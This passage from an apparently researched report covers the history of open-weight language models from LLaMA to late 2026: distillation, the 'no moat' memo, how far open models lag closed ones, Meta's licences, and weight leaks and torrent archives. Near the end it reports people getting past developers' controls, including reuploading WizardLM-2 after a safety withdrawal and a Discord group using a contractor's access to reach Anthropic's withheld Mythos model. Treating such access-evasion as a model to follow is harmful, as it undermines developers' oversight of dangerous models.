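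Later work extended that last result much further. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers introduced Orca, a 13B LLaMA trained on millions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers that included their reasoning. It more than doubled Vicuna's score on a set of hard reasoning problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, from its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, the model solved 47 percent.

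These results show that the 2023 study's title was too sweeping, but they don't contradict its findings, because it tested only simple imitation of everyday chats and noted that better methods might work. Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability when the stronger model's outputs include its reasoning steps, the examples are numerous and the weaker model is already capable enough to learn from them.

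### Rebuilding LLaMA without Meta's licence

Posting the weights on 4chan had not changed LLaMA's licence, and a company selling a product based on the model was much easier to sue than an anonymous hobbyist. Some developers therefore trained a replacement, as EleutherAI had tried to do for GPT-3. Their job was easier than EleutherAI's because Meta's paper described both the architecture and the mixture of training text.

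Together, a cloud-computing company in California, announced RedPajama with several university groups on 17 April. They first followed Meta's description of LLaMA's training data to assemble 1.2 trillion tokens of similar text, which they published for anyone to use. From May they also released their own models, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of the Koala team used the RedPajama text to train OpenLLaMA, a closer copy of Meta's model, on chips that Google lent them. They released the first unfinished version on 28 April. *Koala vs. OpenLLaMA*, a page in the software company Sapling's model catalogue, lists versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the model. Koala's terms allowed only noncommercial use. OpenLLaMA did about as well as the original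 on most of the tests its developers ran.

Replication cost far more than fine-tuning. Meta used 135,000 chip-hours to train LLaMA 13B, which would cost $270,000 at Presser's assumed rate of $2 an hour. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned the same model for about $300. Neither project rebuilt the 65B version, so people who wanted the strongest model still had to use Meta's weights.

The rebuilds avoided Meta's licence but not every other legal claim. RedPajama's text included the pirated Books3 collection until Books3's host withdrew it over copyright complaints. Nomic replaced LLaMA with EleutherAI's GPT-J, fine-tuning it to produce GPT4All-J, which it released under the Apache licence. This removed Meta's conditions, but the new model had still been trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using those answers to develop competing models.

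These projects also weaken the claim that an open alternative to LLaMA required the leak, because their developers worked from Meta's published description and did not need the weights. The leaked model's popularity probably did make a free replacement seem more urgent.

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially, and the rebuilds lost most of their purpose. Vicuna's developers moved to it two weeks later. Willison had predicted in March that unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would mainly prove that such models could run at home, and people would then build on something else. People did move on within five months, but to another Meta model.

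### What is still in use

Hardly anyone has a reason to run Alpaca, Koala or the original LLaMA in 2026, because much better models are free to download, but the methods have lasted longer. The 2025 survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* describes QLoRA as a standard technique for adapting Llama models. Vicuna's developers turned their experiment with GPT-4 as a judge into a more careful study and went on to run Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models blind.

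Gerganov's program, llama.cpp, has spread furthest. By May 2026 it had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub, and developers had built popular applications around it for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio. It now supports graphics cards as well as ordinary processors and offers several levels of rounding, from 8 bits per weight to less than 2. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026 and released version 1.1.0 of the program that November. People use it to run models from dozens of developers, including gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published itself.

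## The "no moat" memo of spring 2023 and how its predictions fared

In early April 2023, when new chatbots based on LLaMA were appearing almost every week, a senior software engineer at Google named Luke Sernau argued in an internal post that the company was losing to the people making them. He titled the post "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) traces the idea to the investor Warren Buffett and gives examples such as patents, a famous brand and a high cost of entry.

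Google employees shared the document thousands of times over the next few weeks, according to the Bloomberg report *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). Somebody then posted it on a public Discord server, and on 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified the document and removed only formatting and internal links. They added that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Bloomberg named Sernau as the author the next day. He did not respond to its questions, and Google did not comment on the document.

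The published version includes events up to 15 April, so Sernau or somebody else must have updated it after he first posted it.

### What Sernau argued

Sernau thought Google had been watching OpenAI while people outside both companies solved problems that Google still considered open, such as running a language model on a phone. He wrote that these outsiders could start because the leak gave them their first really capable base model.

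He put much of their progress down to LoRA, the method of fine-tuning a model by training a small correction to its weights. Such corrections can build on each other. If one programmer trains a correction that makes a model follow instructions, and another starts from the result and improves its conversation, the final weights are

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A correction of rank 8 mixes only eight rows, but two added together can draw on sixteen. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, 512 such corrections could in principle add up to any change. Sernau concluded that volunteers could keep improving a model cheaply, while a company that trained a new one from scratch would throw away all the improvements made to the old one.

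The algebra is right, but it shows only that many small corrections can add up to a large change, not that the change is an improvement. If two people each start from the original weights, their corrections may interfere when somebody combines them.

Sernau also expected small models to overtake large ones. A LoRA correction cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so people could try many ideas in the time a large company needed to try one. He advised Google to take models with fewer than 20 billion weights more seriously, and thought small, carefully chosen sets of examples could make up for a lack of data.

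Individuals also had the advantage of being less constrained by licences. Meta's terms kept companies from building products on LLaMA, but Sernau thought it impractical to prosecute people experimenting at home, so they could use new models immediately. He argued that customers would not pay Google for a restricted model once a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner. Since most of the new work used LLaMA's architecture, Meta could put it straight into its own products, and had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". He wanted Google to do deliberately what Meta had done by accident. Google already gave away the code for Chrome and Android and profited from being at the centre of what others built on them. It could do the same by publishing the weights of its smaller language models. Keeping them secret would not work for long anyway,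 because researchers regularly left for competitors and took their knowledge with them.

All of this depended on the open models being nearly as good as the closed ones. Sernau wrote that Google's models had only a slight edge and that the best open ones were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes his most prominent evidence, a chart from Vicuna's developers that showed how GPT-4 scored several models. LLaMA 13B got 68 percent of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca 76 percent, Vicuna 92 percent and Google's Bard 93 percent. Sernau relied on the chart even though he called this method of evaluation "suspect".

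He also added labels to show how quickly the models had followed each other, and wrongly put Vicuna one week after Alpaca. His timeline dates Vicuna to 19 March, but its developers announced it on 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca.

Sernau also cited evidence from human raters, namely the Koala team's comparisons and a test in which people preferred the volunteer-built Open Assistant to ChatGPT 48.3 percent of the time. A study of imitation models by Gudibande and colleagues, published later in May, gave reason to distrust such ratings.

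### The replies in 2023

Sernau said little about the cost of the base model. Anyone could adapt LLaMA for $100, but only because Meta had already trained it, and the largest version alone had taken about $2 million of computing at the rental price Presser assumed. Sernau answered that Cerebras had since trained a family of models from scratch and released them, so people no longer depended on LLaMA. According to The Next Platform, these models had between 111 million and 13 billion weights and a licence that allowed commercial use. But Cerebras is an AI chip company, so its release gave hobbyists a second corporate supplier and didn't show that they could do without one.

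Others thought AI companies had a moat that Sernau had missed. In Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, the researcher Nathan Lambert agreed that a model did not protect a company, but argued that the company's users did. They got into the habit of using its products, he wrote, and their requests gave it varied, realistic fine-tuning data that outsiders would struggle to collect. Rickard (2023), in *The New AI Moats*, disagreed that data offered such protection, since GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion were trained on public data and a developer who lacked good examples could get another company's model to write them.

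Some critics went after the memo's author. Latent Space's *No Moat*, the notes to a podcast, quotes an unnamed chief executive who said that Sernau did not seem to work on AI at Google and that "software engineers don't understand moats". The notes also point out that OpenAI had lost $540 million the year before and might need as much as $100 billion more, and treat this as support for the memo. These figures could equally count against the memo, because a high cost of entry is a classic moat, and very few others can afford to compete at the top if doing so costs $100 billion.

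Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford University laboratory, objected to treating companies and the open community as opponents. It pointed out that Google had openly released its T5 language models, and worried that Google and OpenAI were now considering working without the open community.

In July, Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether the memo was real. Hassabis thought it was, and though he had not read it in detail, he disagreed with its conclusions. He said Google and DeepMind had made many of the field's breakthroughs over the previous decade, and he would bet on them to make the next ones. He also thought companies had to consider safety, since people who could not build a powerful model might still be able to modify one for harmful purposes.

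That was a reasonable case for Google continuing to invent things, but it did not address Sernau's point that people take their inventions with them when they leave. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the architecture behind these chatbots, and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT.

### How far behind open models are

In 2026 SemiAnalysis, which had published the memo, tested how quickly open models had caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the years since 2022 into three periods and uses different tests for each, because a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well on it. The tests for 2023 were school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, trivia and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, averaged 75.7 on a scale where 100 was the best result of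 the period. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, averaged 39.9.

Llama 2 was newer and stronger than the models Sernau had written about, so he was badly wrong about how close those models were to ChatGPT. He was closer to right about the direction. The table shows how long open models took to match the closed model that had set the standard at the start of each period. The latest period has two such closed models.

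| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, updated version, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The time to catch up roughly halved from each period to the next, but three periods are a small sample. The closed companies had also usually released a better model by the time anyone caught up. When Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year.

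*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

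The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind when Raschka measured it 29 days later. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so Raschka's figures do not show a steady decline. Figures from the research group Epoch AI do not show one either. It first put the average lag on its own index at three months, but found an average of four months for the period since January 2026.

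In *Prediction*, Dborin drew a straight line through the earlier scores and projected that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind the frontier.

Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and Cloutier and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust their own scores. They preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher.

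Comparing release dates also understates the gap, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An open model that matches a closed one three months after its release may be much further behind the company's unreleased models.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore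 put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but still well below the best closed American models.

These three assessments used different tests, so they cannot show whether the gap in cybersecurity widened again between the summer and October. All three found a gap measured in months.

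### Companies build them

Sernau made two claims that people often merge. The first, that freely available models would stay close to the best closed ones, has largely come true since 2024. The second was that ordinary people would build these freely available models. He wrote that the barrier to entry had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

That describes fine-tuning well, but hobbyists don't train any of the leading open models from scratch. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon and OpenAI, which have all published weights, are companies with access to large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A gaming card performing a hundred trillion operations a second would need more than 1,800 years to do that many. The largest LLaMA had 65.2 billion weights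 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a tenth as many as Kimi K2.5.

The closed companies still use far more computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times its figure for Kimi K2.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies have made most of the strongest open models of 2026 despite a shortage of chips, although they might be further ahead without it.

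The best open models have also become enormous, the opposite of what Sernau expected. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion. Even at 4 bits per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, compared with about 4 for the LLaMA that people ran on their laptops in 2023.

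Small models did improve a great deal. Cloutier and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, from Alibaba, came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. But the same techniques worked on large models too, so the small ones never overtook them.

Sernau's idea of building on earlier work instead of starting over has fared better. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had come out only in July. Improvements accumulated much as Sernau had predicted, but a company made them, on a model far too big for a laptop.

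### People kept paying

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, which has never released the weights of its Claude models, added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. Most of the open models in their comparison came out during that time or shortly before it. If Sernau had been right about customers, companies that sold access to closed models would have struggled as open ones caught up.

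Part of the reason is that customers buy more than a set of weights. In May 2025 Anthropic made Claude Code generally available. This program lets the model edit files, run commands and work through a programming job. Cloutier and colleagues credit the company's growth to the combination of model and program. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, but they considered it no better to use. A few months' lead can also be worth a lot to a business when the newer model finishes work that the older one gets wrong.

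Large open models are not free to use, either. Someone has to supply the 1,500 gigabytes of memory, and most customers pay a company to do it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. Once Moonshot has published the weights, other companies can run them too, so competition may lower Kimi's price in a way that it cannot lower Claude's.

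Open models now have a large share of the market by volume. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and uses figures from different months, and a token from a cheap model brings in less money than one from an expensive model. Still, it shows that many businesses find an open model good enough for at least some of their work.

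In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated tasks. He also thinks closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, a stronger version of the point he made against Sernau in 2023. In his view, whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on technical ability, because somebody has to pay for each new model.

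### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google followed Sernau's advice about its small models. It publishes the weights of its Gemma series, whose April 2026 version has 31 billion weights, and keeps its larger Gemini models on its own servers. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. Sernau had warned that open models would eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance, and gpt-oss was only a small change. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A two-point lead on one index doesn't show that open models have eclipsed OpenAI, but they are closer to doing so than they were in 2023.

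Hassabis's bet has not gone badly either. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, behind an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that shared first place. Google had not been that close to the top since February.

Meta gained less than Sernau expected. Programmers wrote a great deal of free software for LLaMA, and for two years most people built on Meta's models. But Meta's competitors could use the same software, including llama.cpp. Moonshot and DeepSeek gained the tools and the audience without any leak of their own models. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a model that people could use only through the company's servers.

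The advantage Sernau saw in ignoring licences has also mostly disappeared. It mattered when the best available weights were leaked and licensed only for noncommercial use. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as open without restrictions on use, so a company can build on them as freely as a hobbyist can.

### DeepSeek and the distillation dispute

The memo's argument became urgent for investors in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, R1's base model, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but it was far less than people assumed American companies were spending. On 27 January, the chip-maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer of its chips.

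Share prices recovered, and companies bought more chips than before. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but the customers who later moved to open models chose newer ones such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

OpenAI said that same January that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers, a method called distillation that was also used to make Alpaca. Sernau had noted in 2023 that Vicuna's developers got around OpenAI's restrictions by using conversations people had posted online, and he counted such data among the outsiders' strengths. He did not consider that a model trained to copy a competitor's answers depends on the competitor to keep producing better ones.

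By 2026 the US government was treating distillation as a security matter. That autumn the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) regards this accusation, new complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its anti-distillation measures as all aimed directly at Chinese models.

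Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained Kimi K3 and, according to 佘, replied that the model's gains came from the company's own architecture. 佘 lists several of Moonshot's inventions, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way for the model to refer back to earlier text, and argues that distillation could not have produced them.

That is true of the inventions, but it does not show where the training examples came from. A company can design an original architecture and then train it partly on another model's answers.

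Chinese developers released no major model for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and 佘 acknowledges that many people took this as a sign of guilt. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, 佘 presented it as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress was all distillation. Neither inference is very strong. Two months is a short gap between major models, and developers may have had other reasons for it. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, which is when a developer would normally use another model's answers. Moonshot could have collected such answers before the defences improved, or found a way past them.

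佘 reports that some people go further and credit open models' breakthroughs to distillation, so they believe blocking it would stop these models' rise. Cloutier and colleagues say other laboratories work out what made a leading closed model better and reproduce the advance in their own models, and that distillation only speeds this up. Their account fits the public evidence better, since Moonshot has described technical advances of its own. In either account, the three-month lag is partly the time it takes to copy, and copying alone can bring a developer close behind the closed companies but not past them.

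## July 2023 to December 2026: official releases, new leaks and torrent archives

Luke Sernau had advised Google to publish model weights deliberately, after Meta's had become public by accident. Meta did so first, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak. This time it let most companies build products on the model.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

The new licence also let people pass the weights on to others, as they had done in March without Meta's permission. Meta still asked people to fill in a form and wait for approval. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast recorded as the model came out, Simon Willison called the form "kind of stupid", since he had already downloaded a copy that afternoon without it. TheBloke, who had posted the complete Koala chatbot in the spring, also had Llama 2 on Hugging Face.

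In other ways Meta had become more guarded. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Llama 2's licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter Meta's big competitors. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licence also prohibited training other models on Llama 2's answers, so nobody could lawfully copy Llama 2 the way Stanford had copied OpenAI's model.

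The LLaMA paper had described the model's training text in enough detail for the RedPajama project to reassemble it, but the Llama 2 paper gave much less detail, too little for anyone to repeat this. Willison wondered whether Meta said less because Sarah Silverman was suing it over the pirated books in LLaMA's training text. Meta also held back the version of Llama 2 with 34 billion weights because it had run out of time to test it for harmful answers.

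### Did the leak change Meta's mind?

Yann LeCun has come closest to saying that it did. He told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by how many researchers and developers wanted the leaked model. People wrote to him, to Mark Zuckerberg and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and LeCun summarized their message as "You have to open-source that stuff." The leaders then held weekly calls about what to do with the next version. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, or what would happen if somebody used it for a hacking spree. In LeCun's account, Zuckerberg settled the matter by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

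In an interview that June, before he announced a decision, Zuckerberg had accepted that LLaMA leaked because Meta had shared it with so many researchers, and he liked what people had done with it. Meta could now run its own copies on less hardware thanks to llama.cpp, and its staff were learning from outsiders' fine-tuning experiments. He had not seen any reputable company break the licence by putting the model into a product. By then he was mostly asking how to release the next version.

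But Meta's leaders had been arguing about openness before the leak, and LLaMA's application form was a compromise. The New York Times reports that LeCun had always wanted to publish the company's models so that outsiders would improve them, and that Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, warned that this could attract regulators. LeCun attributed the restrictions on LLaMA to the reception of Galactica, Meta's science model. The last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, he wrote, people "threw vitriol at our face".

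Competition mattered too. Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, recalls in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that ChatGPT upended big technology companies and that Meta's leadership made a chat model one of its main priorities. LeCun later told the story again to Steven Levy, the journalist who had written down the hacker ethic, at the VivaTech conference. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts that he and Bosworth argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg agreed. Its account of the talk doesn't mention the leak.

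None of these people says that Meta would have kept Llama 2 closed if LLaMA hadn't leaked, but the leak probably made the decision to release it easier. It showed Meta what happened when outsiders had the weights, which its lawyers had not wanted to test. Outsiders had improved the model for free, and after four months the main harm to Meta was an angry letter from two senators. The leak also made a second attempt at restricting access look pointless. Meta could have learned the same things from a fully open release in February, but it had been unwilling to risk one.

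Meta's public reasons for releasing its models were unrelated to the leak. Fortune (2023) reports that Meta argued many developers testing a model would find problems and make it safer. In July 2024 Zuckerberg added a commercial reason. He said Meta did not make its money by selling access to its models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's and Google's app stores.

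### Meta closes up and opens again

Meta kept publishing Llama models for almost two years. By November 2024 people had downloaded them more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert told Goldman that over 90 percent of the open models then in use were based on Llama. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, complained that Meta was "polluting" the term "open source" by applying it to models with restrictive licences and secret training data. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared such critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music.

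The conditions changed from one version to the next.

| Model | Released | Who can get the weights from Meta | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Noncommercial research only |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | People who fill in a form; they may pass the weights on | Limit of 700 million users; no training other models on its answers |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | As for Llama 2 | People may train other models on its answers if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
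| Llama 4 | April 2025 | As for Llama 2 | As for Llama 3.1, but no licence for people or companies based in the EU |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone | Apache 2.0 licence, with no limits on commercial use |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone | Meta's own licence, with limits on commercial use |

The European restriction covers Llama models that handle images as well as text, such as Llama 4, so someone living in Paris, where Meta's researchers built the first LLaMA, has no licence to run Llama 4 at home.

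Meta released two versions of Llama 4, the last in the series, and announced a third, Behemoth, with about two trillion weights, which it never published. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in Meta's products, was closed when it came out on 8 April 2026, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg promising that open models would follow. LeCun had left Meta by the time he spoke at VivaTech. When Levy remarked that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch for open models, LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch", a reference to the programming library that Meta's researchers had created.

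Zuckerberg kept the promise that summer. On 10 August, Meta published a model with 30 billion weights, distilled from Muse and meant for people's own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also said it would publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

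Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 until 15 October, after version 1.3 had come out at the start of September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say whether it would ever publish the weights of 1.3. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the October model, Muse Spark Open, is the older version. Meta may be making a habit of selling its best model and giving away the previous one, but it has done so only once.

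Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) defends "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 1,632 gigabytes. To run it at home, a user needs two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, and a version whose weights somebody has rounded to about one byte each, as hobbyists did with LLaMA. By early December, however, Sebastian Raschka's ranking put Amazon's Ergo ahead of Muse Spark Open and every other American open-weight model.

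### Mistral's magnet links

Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's lead researchers, left Meta in 2023 to help found Mistral, a company in Paris. On 27 September the company announced its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on X with no explanation. A magnet link is a short address that a torrent program uses to find people sharing the files. Mistral announced its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same way on 8 December.

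In March 2023 somebody had jokingly proposed that Meta distribute LLaMA by torrent to save bandwidth. Less than seven months later, one of LLaMA's creators was running Mistral, a company that distributed its own models by torrent. Mistral had chosen to publish these models under the Apache licence, so its torrents released nothing against the developer's wishes. The torrents cost little to run and were good advertising to programmers who remembered the leak.

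Mistral soon had a real leak. In late January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev posted a model on Hugging Face, with its 70 billion weights already rounded for use with llama.cpp, and a link appeared on 4chan. People who tried "miqu" found it surprisingly good and noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only through its own servers. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had made by training Llama 2 further.

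Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the person who posted the files "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be removed. Mistral could joke about the leak because it had better models by then. He also said the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark in the weights would survive even if the leaker deleted everything else, unlike the download link left among LLaMA's files.

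The leaker had posted only rounded weights, which are awkward to fine-tune. Hobbyists converted them back to 16 bits, which could not restore the lost precision but worked well enough to build new models on miqu. Those models had no licence from Mistral, so a careful company would have avoided them.

Meta had another leak six months later, on 22 July 2024, when a torrent said to contain the largest version of Llama 3.1 appeared on 4chan. Users of Reddit's LocalLLaMA forum passed it on and reported a size of about 820 gigabytes, close to the 810 that 405 billion weights take up at two bytes each. This doesn't prove that the files were genuine, but almost nobody needed to check, because Meta published the official ones the next day. Nobody has established who was responsible for the leak. Other companies were due to offer the model on their own servers at launch, so people outside Meta presumably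 had it already.

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and miqu leaked after their developers gave the files to outsiders, and Llama 3.1 probably leaked the same way. NovelAI's stolen image generator is the exception.

### Copying what is already public

Published weights may not stay available. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B for download and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a better replacement. The newer model is fine for building a chatbot, but a researcher repeating an experiment needs the original weights and has to hope that someone else kept a copy.

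A site called Pirate Face makes torrents of models that are already public on Hugging Face under the Apache or MIT licences, both of which allow anyone to redistribute them. It counts more than 669,000 eligible models. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises magnet links "that can never be taken down", with "no single owner or point of failure". The site also lists each file's checksum, a digital fingerprint that lets a downloader confirm that a copy from a stranger matches the one on Hugging Face.

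This preserves weights rather than freeing them. The person who posted LLaMA overrode Meta's decision about who could have it, but the developer of a model under the Apache licence has already agreed to copying, and a copy gives nobody new access. It does keep the model available if a host later removes it, for good reasons or bad. Pirate Face's list includes a version of Alibaba's Qwen altered with Heretic, the project that took down its Llama models after a legal notice from Meta.

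WizardLM-2 falls between an official release and a leak. Microsoft researchers published it under the Apache licence on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it put it back online. The licence cannot be revoked, so they had the right to do this, but they were also overriding the developer's decision to withdraw the model over safety.

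Torrents work only while people keep sharing the files, so the promise that they live forever is exaggerated. Every trending model on Pirate Face's front page had fewer than ten people sharing it, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, had one. For now, the downloads can also draw on Hugging Face's servers, which hides the problem. If Hugging Face removed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the one volunteer stopped sharing it, the torrent would stop working. LLaMA spread so well because thousands of people wanted it in the same week. Few people will use most of a terabyte to store a model they can still get elsewhere.

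### Using a closed model without taking it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It let about 40 companies use the model to improve their defences. Members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

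The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading, because the article describes people using Mythos on computers they did not control and mentions no copy of the weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access by closing the route they used or shutting down that copy of the model, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But Anthropic first had to notice the access, and the group was reportedly still using Mythos when Bloomberg's story came out.

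David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. LLaMA's 4,000 recipients had posed the same problem. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could breach the model, China must have done so already. China may have, but the group had the help of a contractor's access, and sending a model questions requires much less access than copying it.

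### How developers guard weights

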